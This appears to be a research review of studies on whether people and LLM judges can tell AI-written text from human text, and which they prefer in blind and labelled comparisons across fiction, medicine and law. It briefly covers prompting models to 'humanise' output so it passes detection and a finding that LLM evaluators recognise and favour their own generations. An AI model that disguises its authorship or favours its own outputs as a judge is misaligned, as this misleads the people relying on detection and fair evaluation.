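Real judges don't always follow this table. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that the predicted advantage of judging items in pairs sometimes fails to appear when people must distinguish two kinds of item. Some judges also tend to favour the first item or the second, as Landy describes in *Signal Detection Theory*, and this lowers their score. Still, most of the accuracy figures below come from judges who saw one text at a time, and detection will probably be somewhat easier in a pairwise evaluation.

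### Lay readers

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five stories, news articles or recipes. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 49.9% of the time when it was its successor, GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Workers in the GPT-3 groups called about two-thirds of the passages human, and they were about as confident as those in the GPT-2 groups.

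Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, got a similar result with 4,600 people and self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of newer models from 2025 and 2026, covering text, images and voices. Judges' accuracy was clearly above 50% in only two of the 24 results for text. In one, 576 readers of Hungarian narratives were right 66% of the time. In the other, 21 women chatted with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that people who aren't looking for a machine may miss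 signs they would otherwise notice.

Ramos's count of two probably understates how often people can detect AI text, because the review bases its margins of error on the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each judge read. In one of the studies, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Under the review's method, this result is not clearly above chance, because with a sample of two, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy rate of 34%.

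In November 2026, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues published *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, a harder test in which the "AI" texts were six real posts from before 2020, refined by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Google's small Gemma 3 model. The 214 participants were right 49% of the time and tended to assume a human author when unsure. Each saw one original and three altered posts, so calling everything human would have scored 25% and calling everything altered 75%. The 49% therefore depends partly on how willing people were to say "altered", as well as on their ability to tell the difference.

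*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that 1,054 participants could not tell news written by six models from news written by people. This is weak evidence, because about 98% of the items were machine-written, leaving fewer than 50 judgements of human text, and the models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper states that the 1,054 participants each judged at least five items, which would give over 5,000 judgements, but it reports 2,318.

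### Domain experts

Experts in a subject do not seem to be much better than lay readers at recognising machine text about it. These are some of the results in Ramos's review:

| Judges | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 63 university lecturers | Academic writing in German | Right on 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts |
| 45 mental-health clinicians | Replies to newspaper readers' questions | Could not distinguish AI from expert advice |
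| 20 oral and facial surgeons | Full research manuscripts | 54% correct |
| 17 medical-school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% correct |
| 2 physical therapy admissions raters | Personal statements | 97% and 99% correct |
| 2 expert poets | Poetry | Both identified the AI poem |

The lecturers' hit rate of 57% and false-alarm rate of 36% give a d′ of about 0.53, which corresponds to 65% correct in pairs. This is a modest ability, but "only slightly better than chance" should not be read as meaning that such judges can't tell the difference. The poets' result is less impressive than it looks, because if each poet chose between two poems, both would be right a quarter of the time by guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which lay readers of poetry were right only 46.6% of the time.

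Ramos also lists a score of 28% for 20 university instructors who judged translations into Arabic. This is a hit rate, meaning how often they correctly identified a machine translation. Without the false-alarm rate, which is how often they called a human translation machine-made, readers can't tell whether the low score means the instructors failed to distinguish the two. If the false-alarm rate were only 10%, a hit rate of 28% would indicate some real ability.

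*LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which researchers who review papers on human-computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance at telling whether a human or a machine had written abstracts. The diabetes specialists in Guo and colleagues' study mostly guessed right. The difference may come from the texts, since a short abstract in a rigid format reveals less of a model's habits than a long answer to a patient. It may also come from the judges, since a surgeon's training, for example, helps with spotting errors about surgery but doesn't teach how a chatbot tends to phrase things.

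### People who write with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, provide the best evidence that some people can reliably recognise machine text. They took 150 articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had models write a counterpart to each using its title, subtitle and approximate length. Freelancers read the 300 articles one at a time, without titles. For each, they judged whether a human or a machine wrote it, rated their confidence and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision.

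In the first batch of 60 articles, the machine-written ones came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four annotators who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, correctly identified 56.7% of the machine articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. Their d′ was about 0.1, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five annotators who regularly used models for writing or editing identified 92.7% of the machine articles and mislabeled 3.3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3. If the assumptions of signal detection theory hold, annotators with that d′ would pick out the machine's answer in about 99% of pairs.

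Those five, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, then judged four more batches. The machine-written text came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o paraphrased sentence by sentence, OpenAI's o1-pro, and o1-pro with instructions to "humanise" its writing. The researchers based these instructions on the clues the experts had said they looked for.

| Expert | Hit rate, all batches | False-alarm rate, all batches | Hit rate, humanised o1-pro |
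|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |

The experts' majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300. Individual experts were less reliable. Expert 3, who had done well on articles by GPT-4o and Claude, judged almost every article in the last batch to be human-written.

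The researchers chose these five for their accuracy, although the paper's title suggests that frequent users in general have this skill. One came from the original group of five annotators. To find the others, Russell and colleagues recruited ten more frequent users with a background in writing or editing and gave them five articles that had fooled most of the original group. The five who passed then judged the full first batch, and the four who scored at least 90% became experts. At least four of the ten therefore had the skill, and perhaps more did, since those who failed the short test never judged the full batch.

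Selecting people by their scores on the first batch also inflates those scores. The later batches don't have this problem, and the experts still averaged about 90% accuracy on them. So the skill is real, but nobody knows how common it is. The models date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since.

The four poor detectors included a writer and a copywriter who had also published as an author, so writing for a living was not enough to make someone a good detector. One of the four, who worked in finance, used chatbots every day. The experts differed in regularly using models for writing, and in whatever personal aptitude the selection picked out. Testing a random sample of frequent users would separate the effect of that use from the effect of aptitude.

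### A paired test in which everyone had a chatbot

Few of these studies used pairs, so a large paired experiment from April 2026 looks especially relevant. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) showed 251 judges pairs of opinion pieces about remote work and asked which one a human had written. Over 1,999 comparisons, judges chose the "treatment" document over the "control" document 54.13% of the time.

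All 21 writers had the same chatbot, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Writers in the treatment group saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions, and control writers did not. Most writers in both groups pasted in a chatbot answer almost word for word. The 54.13% is therefore the rate at which judges took a warned writer's text for the more human one, and a d′ calculated from it would not measure how well judges can tell people from machines.

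The result is fragile even as evidence about warnings. Tabach's significance test treats all 1,999 responses as independent, though they concern only 41 documents. One warned writer never sent the chatbot a message, and judges chose that writer's two documents 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two documents, the figure for warned writers falls to 52.11%. If all documents appeared about equally often, roughly 1,800 comparisons remain, and 52.11% of that many falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

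Those two documents are the experiment's closest comparison of human and machine writing, and the judges' success with them is close to the 75% in the worked example above. But both documents come from one person. Judges also had little text to judge, since they read only 150-word previews in 76.3% of comparisons. Judges who answered in under 10.6 seconds did not favour the warned writers.

### Which cues help and which mislead

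People who score at chance are not necessarily guessing at random. Jakesch and colleagues found that their participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, so they must have shared some ideas about what machine writing looks like. Many of those ideas were wrong. The researchers compared the features that made people suspect a machine with those that really distinguished the machine texts, and other studies allow a similar check:

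| Cue | How judges took it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition or nonsense | Machine | Valid for the older models in Jakesch and colleagues' study |
| Grammatical errors | Machine, for many lay readers | Misleading, as human texts had more errors |
| Long words and rare word pairs | Machine | Misleading, as they were commoner in human texts |
| First person, family topics | Human | No use in either direction |
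| Favourite words of chatbots, such as "testament" and "crucial" | Machine, for experienced users | Useful, though people also use these words |
| Contractions and slang | Human | Misled Expert 3 about o1-pro |

If participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study had relied only on the first cue, their accuracy would have risen from 51.7% to 58.8%, but the false cues cancelled out this advantage. The researchers then used people's mistaken ideas to select machine-written self-descriptions that would seem human. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the self-descriptions that people had written.

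The workers in Clark and colleagues' study mostly commented on form, such as spelling and style, and drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. For example, some attributed errors to a machine's poor writing, while others attributed them to human fallibility.

The experts in Russell and colleagues' study mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, and originality in 23.7%. These percentages count how often experts mentioned a cue, whether or not their verdict was right. They noticed lists of exactly three items, the pattern "not only ... but also", quotations in which every speaker sounded alike, and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says" where a model switches to "notes" and "explains". One expert had good reason to look at names, because an Emily or a Sarah appeared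 in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Vocabulary also came up in 31% of the explanations for false alarms, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve".

Cues also go out of date. Russell and colleagues, summarizing the experts' clues, describe AI text as avoiding dashes, but GDPval's researchers noticed the opposite in OpenAI's models. Claude's frequent use of the first person would count as a sign of human writing under the rules of thumb that Jakesch and colleagues recorded. An unfamiliar model can mislead even a good detector. Expert 2, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary, identified 80% of its articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written ones in that batch.

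Asking a model to disguise its writing may not work either. In Joos and colleagues' experiment, the more detailed prompts made alteration easier to spot, including one that told the model not to sound like AI.

### Does training help?

Brief training helps very little. Clark and colleagues gave 1,170 new workers one of three kinds of training before asking them to judge GPT-3's text. Some read advice on which features to trust, some practised on three texts and saw the correct answers with explanations, and others practised on three pairs of texts. Accuracy reached 55% at best. Only practice on single texts had a significant effect overall, and even its effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

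In Jakesch and colleagues' study, participants who were told after each judgement whether they had been right were 51.2% accurate, and those paid for correct answers were 51.6% accurate. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, but inconsistencies in their data make this hard to rely on. Tabach found no such change over a session.

The experts in Russell and colleagues' study received no training or feedback. They had presumably learned from months of reading and correcting chatbots' prose, which is far more practice than three examples. Judges who grade one model's answers for weeks may be getting the same kind of practice, and asking them to guess the source only on the first day would not show whether they later learned to recognize that model's answers.

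### LLM judges

A general-purpose language model can often recognise machine text, but its success depends on which model wrote it. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a simple prompt asking whether each of their 300 articles was human or AI-generated. It caught 100% of GPT-4o's articles, 93.3% of Claude's and 56.7% of o1-pro's, but 6.7% of the humanised ones. Its overall false-alarm rate was 6.7%. Giving it the experts' list of clues and having it reason step by step raised the overall detection rate from 71.3% to 78%, but did not improve detection of humanised articles and increased false alarms to 10.7%.

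Newer general-purpose LLMs are still worse than specialised software at detecting AI text. *READER* (2026) presents a small model trained for this task and compares it with five general-purpose LLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The detector was 20% to 40% more accurate. The comparison used the detector's own test set, which may favour it, and the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is unable to recognise machine-written text.

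Recognising machine text is different from recognising one's own. GPT-4o identified all of GPT-4o's articles as machine-written, but it did almost as well on Claude's, so it was probably responding to features that the two models share. OpenAI's o1 caught 93.3% of GPT-4o's articles but only 40% of those by o1-pro, a version of the same model. The opposite pattern would be more likely if o1 were especially good at recognising its own style.

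These models were asked whether a text was AI-generated, but not whether they had written it themselves. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng tested this with news summaries and found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those of other models and people more accurately than chance. An LLM judge may therefore have information about an answer's source that its instructions don't give, though results for one model and one type of text are weak evidence about others.

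### What an average can hide

Average accuracy can conceal large differences between judges. Suppose nine out of ten judges can only guess at the source, and the tenth is right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy is 54.5%, which most papers would describe as close to chance, even though one judge almost always identifies the source. An average of 75% in pairs is also ambiguous. Every judge might have a d′ of 0.95, or half might identify the machine's answer every time while the other half guess.

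Ramos notes that most of the reviewed studies report only pooled accuracy rather than each judge's, so they can't distinguish these cases. The researchers also did not select most of the judges for experience with chatbots. A panel of editors or consultants who use a model every day could include many more people like Russell and colleagues' experts.

Recognition changes the model's win rate by *r* × *d*, where *r* is the share of judgments in which the judge recognises the model's answer and *d* is the change in win rate when that happens. Suppose *d* is −20 points and all judges grade the same number of tasks. If one judge in ten always recognises the model's answer and the others never do, the win rate falls by 2 points. If eight in ten recognise it, the win rate falls by 16. The loss is also larger than 2 points if only one judge recognises the answer but grades most of the tasks.

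An evaluator who wants to find such judges needs enough guesses from each. With ten pairs, a judge who guesses at random will get at least eight right about 5% of the time, so a panel of 50 random guessers would include two or three who look like experts. With 60 guesses, it is practically impossible to score 90% by luck. A panel-wide figure such as the blinding index can't replace these individual scores, because it too is an average.

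## Which answer do people prefer when they are not told the source?

Without source labels, lay readers usually choose the machine's answer. Experts mostly do the same when judging answers to questions in their field. The clearest exception is literary prose, where trained readers strongly preferred human writing until researchers trained a model on the books of the author it had to imitate. It is less clear how much of the preference for machine text reflects better answers, since the machine's answer is often longer and the human answer may have been written in a hurry.

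### Literary excerpts

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed the same pairs of texts to trained and general readers. They hired 28 writers from leading American MFA (graduate creative writing) programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers received 20 excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage, then wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words, for $75 and with no deadline. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

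Judges read one human and one machine excerpt in random order. In half of the 10,920 judgements, they chose the excerpt they thought was better written. In the other half, they also saw the author's original and chose the excerpt they thought was closer to it in style. The judges were 516 college-educated general readers recruited online and the 28 writers, who made 1,440 of the judgements and never judged their own work.

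The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. An odds ratio of 1.82 looks as if readers chose the AI text 1.82 times for every time they chose the human one, or 65% of the time. But the analysis enters each judgement twice, once for the AI excerpt and once for the human excerpt, and compares the odds of the two. If *p* is the share of pairs that the AI text wins, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the human text's odds are (1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing one by the other gives

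odds ratio = (*p*/(1 − *p*))², so *p* = √OR / (1 + √OR)

An odds ratio of 1.82 therefore means the AI text won about 57% of pairs. The formula is approximate for the prompted models because the paper averages over three of them, but it agrees with the predicted shares the paper gives elsewhere.

| Models and question | Trained readers: odds ratio | AI win rate | General readers: odds ratio | AI win rate |
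|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe trained readers as having a "six- to eight-fold" preference for human excerpts over those from the prompted models, but these readers chose the human excerpts between two and three times as often as the models' excerpts.

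Results also differed widely between the three models, which the average doesn't show. On quality, trained readers chose Claude's excerpts 43% of the time, which is compatible with no preference, but chose those of GPT-4o and Gemini only 19% of the time. General readers, who judged the same texts, liked GPT-4o's excerpts best, choosing them 62% of the time.

The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o describe each passage. For each author, they then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o, training it further to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the passages used in the test. Both groups of readers preferred the machine's version after this fine-tuning.

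Parts of the set-up favour the fine-tuned models. GPT-4o corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in their output, and the researchers generated a new excerpt when one left out required content. The paper mentions no such editing for the human writers. The models had also been trained on every book by the author. The writers' instructions contained only 20 excerpts, although some writers presumably knew the books.

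The fine-tuned results also come from only 30 machine-written excerpts, one per model, each of which readers compared with three human ones. The paper gives a 95% interval of 52% to 64% for the trained readers' 58% on quality. This is probably too narrow, because it doesn't allow for the same excerpt appearing in several pairs. The trained readers' 74% on style is much firmer evidence.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) reported on 28 expert and 131 lay judges. On quality, the experts chose human text in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted and AI text in 62.2% after fine-tuning. The lay judges chose AI text in 56.0% of pairs with prompting alone and 68.9% after fine-tuning. The experts' 82.7% counts majority verdicts of three experts, so it does not necessarily show a stronger preference than the 73% in the 2025 paper. If three people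 each independently choose the human text with a probability of 73%, the majority will choose it 82% of the time.

The two papers are not independent evidence either. They have the same writers, authors and models and identical agreement figures for the experts, so the expert judgements are probably the same. The 2026 paper mainly adds an analysis of the reasons judges gave and interviews with 21 of the writers.

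A much larger group of readers showed a weaker preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. These readers had chosen to take a quiz about whether AI or humans write better, so they were thinking about authorship as they read.

### Medical questions

The toothpick case that Ayers and colleagues described in 2023 was typical of their results. Across 195 questions, health professionals who were co-authors of the paper preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 judgements. The study used the version of ChatGPT available in December 2022, whose answers averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians' answers. This result shows only that a chatbot could outdo brief, unpaid replies.

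Researchers have since compared machine answers with those of stronger human writers. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tests CaBot, an AI system that discusses difficult cases in the style of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s expert discussants. Five internal medicine physicians compared CaBot's lists of possible diagnoses with the experts' lists, without labels showing the source. On 22 cases, they rated CaBot's lists higher for overall quality, justification, citations and how well the text engaged a learner.

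The physicians also guessed the source, and were right in 16 of 62 trials (26%), compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. Even if the two guesses about each case are treated as one, 8 right out of 31 would be unusual for people guessing at random. They could apparently tell the two kinds of text apart, but usually mistook the machine's for the human's. One physician found "Human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the discussant's. Beliefs about authorship may therefore still have affected their preferences. If these physicians trusted human colleagues more, CaBot may have gained from being mistaken for one.

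Elsewhere the model's lead is smaller or less certain. In *DiaGuide-LLM*, a study of answers for people with diabetes, evaluators preferred the answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in 46.7% of cases and those from health professionals in 23.3%, and rated the two equal in 30.0%. GPT-4o's win rate is 46.7%, 61.7% or 76.7%, depending on whether ties earn it no, half or full credit. The width of the reported intervals implies only about 30 evaluations, or roughly 14 for GPT-4o, 7 for the professionals and 9 ties. A split of 14 to 7 could easily arise by chance. The paper's separate ratings of knowledge, helpfulness and empathy differed significantly, but by small amounts.

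In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, physicians ranked GPT-4's answers highest on average, followed by Meta AI's and then those of verified physicians. This order held across regions and levels of experience, so inexperienced judges do not explain it. By contrast, other studies cited in the paper found ChatGPT's medical answers incomplete, inaccurate or misleading compared with clinicians' answers.

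Several of these studies measure empathy as well as overall preference. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis, combined 13 results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the chatbots' answers scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy than clinicians' answers. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen chatbot answer would seem more empathetic than a randomly chosen clinician's about 73% of the time. In one study outside the pooled result, the Chinese model ERNIE Bot did slightly worse than clinicians.

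The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, which is a much fairer test of what they can write than a forum is. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 human and model responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the human ones on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context less often than the physicians did. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the announcement does not state whether the panel knew which answers were human.

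### Law

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors who teach contract law from the same casebook wrote questions of the kind first-year students ask in office hours. The researchers selected 40 of these, and each professor answered some of them. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without source labels, choosing the answer they would rather give a student.

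Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 75.92% of its comparisons with professors' answers. NotebookLM, a Google tool that could draw on the casebook, won 74.75%. Both were leading systems when the professors judged them in August 2025. Every professor preferred the models' answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. The models' lead was about the same on questions of settled doctrine as on hypothetical cases and legal policy, so it did not depend on questions with a single right answer.

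The least successful professor won 3% of comparisons with the models, and the most successful won 51%, so the claim that AI beats law professors 75% of the time is accurate only as an average. The most successful professor's answers did about as well as the models' answers. Leaving out answers on topics that the professors said they knew less well made little difference, so unfamiliar questions do not explain the range.

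In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people who did not know the source were also more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. The format suited the model better, because lawyers don't usually answer legal problems in one paragraph and these lawyers often took days or weeks to reply. Lawyers also tend to give both sides of an argument and warn that the outcome is uncertain, which is good practice but may be less persuasive.

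### Emotional and moral advice

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), ordinary users and professional therapists rated models' answers above those written by human therapists. The therapists who judged the answers rated ChatGPT's significantly higher on all six scales. Results varied somewhat between models. The paper also measured differences in hedging, use of the first person and emotional tone, any of which could have affected the ratings or revealed the source.

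People have also rated ChatGPT's advice above that of professional columnists. For *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), Piers Howe, Nicolas Fay and colleagues took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed 404 people the columnist's reply beside one from ChatGPT. Participants found ChatGPT's replies more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and could not reliably tell which ones it had written. Despite these ratings, 77% still wanted a human to answer their own questions.

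The lead seems smaller for moral questions. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

### Why trained and general readers disagree about fiction

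*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) lists several earlier experiments on creative writing that seemed to show that experts prefer human writing and lay readers prefer AI writing. Literary experts preferred stories by professional writers to those by models such as GPT-4. Lay readers preferred a small language model's texts to those of average human writers, and in another experiment preferred AI poems to poems by celebrated writers such as Shakespeare. However, the human writing was mostly by professionals in the expert studies and by amateurs in the lay studies, which could account for part of the difference.

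To explain it, Marco and colleagues gathered five collections of stories with ratings from 101 readers and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. They trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader would prefer. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story. This explanation is plausible, but the critics and the lay readers judged different collections, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the stories.

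The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues avoids both problems, because the two groups judged the same pairs. Its results leave little doubt that trained and general readers reacted differently to prompted models, and the reasons they gave suggest why. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges often wrote that a text flowed well or was easier to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the use of imagery. David Foster Wallace was famous for long sentences, but one lay judge complained that they were unbearable in an imitation of his work. For another pair, an expert praised a narrator's idiosyncratic voice, while a lay judge found the same excerpt hard to grasp and preferred the simpler one.

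Expert readers could also favor text because it was easy to read. After learning that they had picked AI text, one writer worried that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier excerpt over the more unusual one.

Trained readers also agreed with one another more than general readers did. On the quality of prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. The general readers' 57% is therefore a slight overall preference in a group whose members often chose differently, not a standard that most of them shared.

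Alternatively, trained readers may have recognized the prompted models' prose and marked it down for its source, and fine-tuning may have changed their preference by hiding the source. Pangram's detection software flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that trained readers were less likely to choose excerpts with high Pangram scores. This adds little evidence because, for the prompted models, nearly every machine text scored close to 1 and nearly every human text close to 0, so the score does little more than label the source. Its estimated effect on quality judgements (−2.01 on the log-odds scale) is almost identical to the estimated difference between AI and human texts (−2.02).

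Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices, but almost none of it after fine-tuning. Readers may have disliked the clichés themselves or taken them as signs of a machine. The experiment did not record readers' guesses about the source, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Outside fiction, expertise does not generally lead people to prefer human text. The law professors, physicians and therapists preferred the models' answers. A likely reason is that chatbots are good at writing complete, orderly and conventionally worded text. Those qualities make a good answer to a student or patient, but conventional wording is a fault in literary prose.

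Medicine may still have its own gap between experts and patients, but the evidence is poor. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physicians' answers the top score of 5.00 on every measure, with a standard deviation of zero, while patients gave the same answers between 2.1 and 2.5. Real raters almost never agree so completely, so the experts were probably treating the physicians' answers as the standard for scoring the rest. If so, the scores are some evidence of what patients dislike in physicians' writing, but not of how highly experts rate it.

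### Length, format, ease and effort

Apart from quality, length is the most obvious explanation for the machines' success. In the comparison by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers were four times as long as the physicians'. In one study cited in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, GPT-3's "full" answers scored higher than its "brief" ones, but even the brief ones scored higher than the clinicians', so length explained only part of the lead.

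Howe and colleagues tested length more directly. In their first experiment, ChatGPT's replies averaged 281 words and the columnists' averaged 142. In a second experiment, with about 400 new participants, they had ChatGPT write replies about as long as the columnists', and participants still preferred ChatGPT's. In the literary experiment, the human writers and the AI had the same word limits, and general readers still preferred the AI text.

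The law study is harder to interpret. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the researchers matched the AI answers to the length and structure of the human ones, but Salinas and colleagues found that longer answers still tended to win. They measured seven features of each answer, including length, organisation, confidence and references to legal sources, and used the differences between answers to predict which would win. The models won more often than predicted, especially where their predicted chances were lowest, so these features cannot explain their whole lead. Part of the lead that the features do explain may also reflect quality, since an answer that covers an important exception will be longer than one that misses it.

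Doctors don't always see length as a merit. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors answered patients' questions either unaided or starting from a model's draft. The answers based on drafts were more detailed, though doctors often worked to shorten them. A judge comparing two finished answers may reward detail that a practising doctor would cut.

In text answers, formatting seems to matter less than length. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between unlabelled answers from two models. Of the style features they measured, length had by far the largest effect, while headings, lists and bold type had small effects. Those votes compare only machine-written answers, so the effect of formatting could differ when only one side uses it. In the law study, organisation had no significant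 positive association with winning. The literary excerpts were ordinary prose, so formatting can't explain why general readers preferred the AI-written ones. These findings don't apply to slides and spreadsheets, where GDPval's graders may have rewarded appearance.

Ease of reading is a good explanation for the preferences of lay judges of fiction, who often gave it as their reason. It doesn't explain the law professors' preferences, because they were less likely to choose answers that scored as easier to read on a formula based on word and sentence length. The formula is a crude measure of clarity, but if the professors preferred the AI answers mainly for their simple wording, easier answers should have won more often.

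How hard the human writers tried clearly matters in some comparisons. A forum reply takes its author a minute or two and shouldn't be treated as a physician's best work. Yet models also did well against MFA writers with no deadline and physicians with unlimited time. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a similar result from a different kind of test, in which evaluators score each answer against criteria that physicians wrote. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0, and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Length may still affect these scores, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Unlimited time also doesn't guarantee effort, since a writer paid $75 per excerpt earns more per hour by finishing quickly.

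These tests make it unlikely that length, format or careless human writers explain all of the machines' success. For answers to questions, quality as the judges understood it probably explains much of their success. The evidence is weaker for prompted fiction, because general readers had only a modest preference for the machines' stories and trained readers rejected those from two of the three models.

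### What a blind win leaves open

Judges can only reward qualities they can assess, so *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests models' answers to 30 patient questions from AskDocs, used different criteria for physicians and lay people. Five physicians rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and potential harm. Ten lay people rated the same answers for ease of understanding, usefulness as a guide to action and trustworthiness. Lay ratings of trustworthiness show whether an answer seems reliable, and a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose may seem very reliable.

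The same caution applies to lay people's willingness to act on legal advice. If the law on a point is unsettled, a lawyer who hedges gives better advice than a model that sounds certain, but the participants could not tell whether the law was settled.

Experts can catch more errors. The law professors flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers, so the models probably didn't win by giving persuasive but wrong answers. But experts can also be lenient towards fluent text. Some of the doctors in *Editing with AI* said they often left a model's answer uncorrected if it was "not completely wrong", even where it differed from their own practice. A judge with a few minutes per pair and no reference to check will probably let some errors through too.

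A preference between short texts also does not show what readers would think of long ones. The literary excerpts had at most 450 words, so readers could judge voice and phrasing but not whether a plot held together over 300 pages. Similarly, the professors chose the answer they would rather give a student, but nobody measured whether students learned more from it.

Finally, a judge who sees only one answer from a model cannot notice how much it resembles the model's other answers. The doctors who edited drafts made few changes, and their answers to different patients became more alike. Readers may like a phrase the first time they see it but tire of it by the tenth story. To test for this, a study would need to show each judge a series of answers from the same source.

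## How much does a source label change what people prefer?

People are usually more likely to prefer a text when it is labelled as human-written. In one experiment, machine-written text won 14 percentage points more often under a human label than under an AI label. Other experiments found larger or smaller effects, and a few found none.

### One story in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same dull story in 99 styles, including a sonnet, a telegram and Cockney dialect. Haverals and Martin chose 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation. For each style, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a short instruction, such as "Rewrite the story as a haiku."

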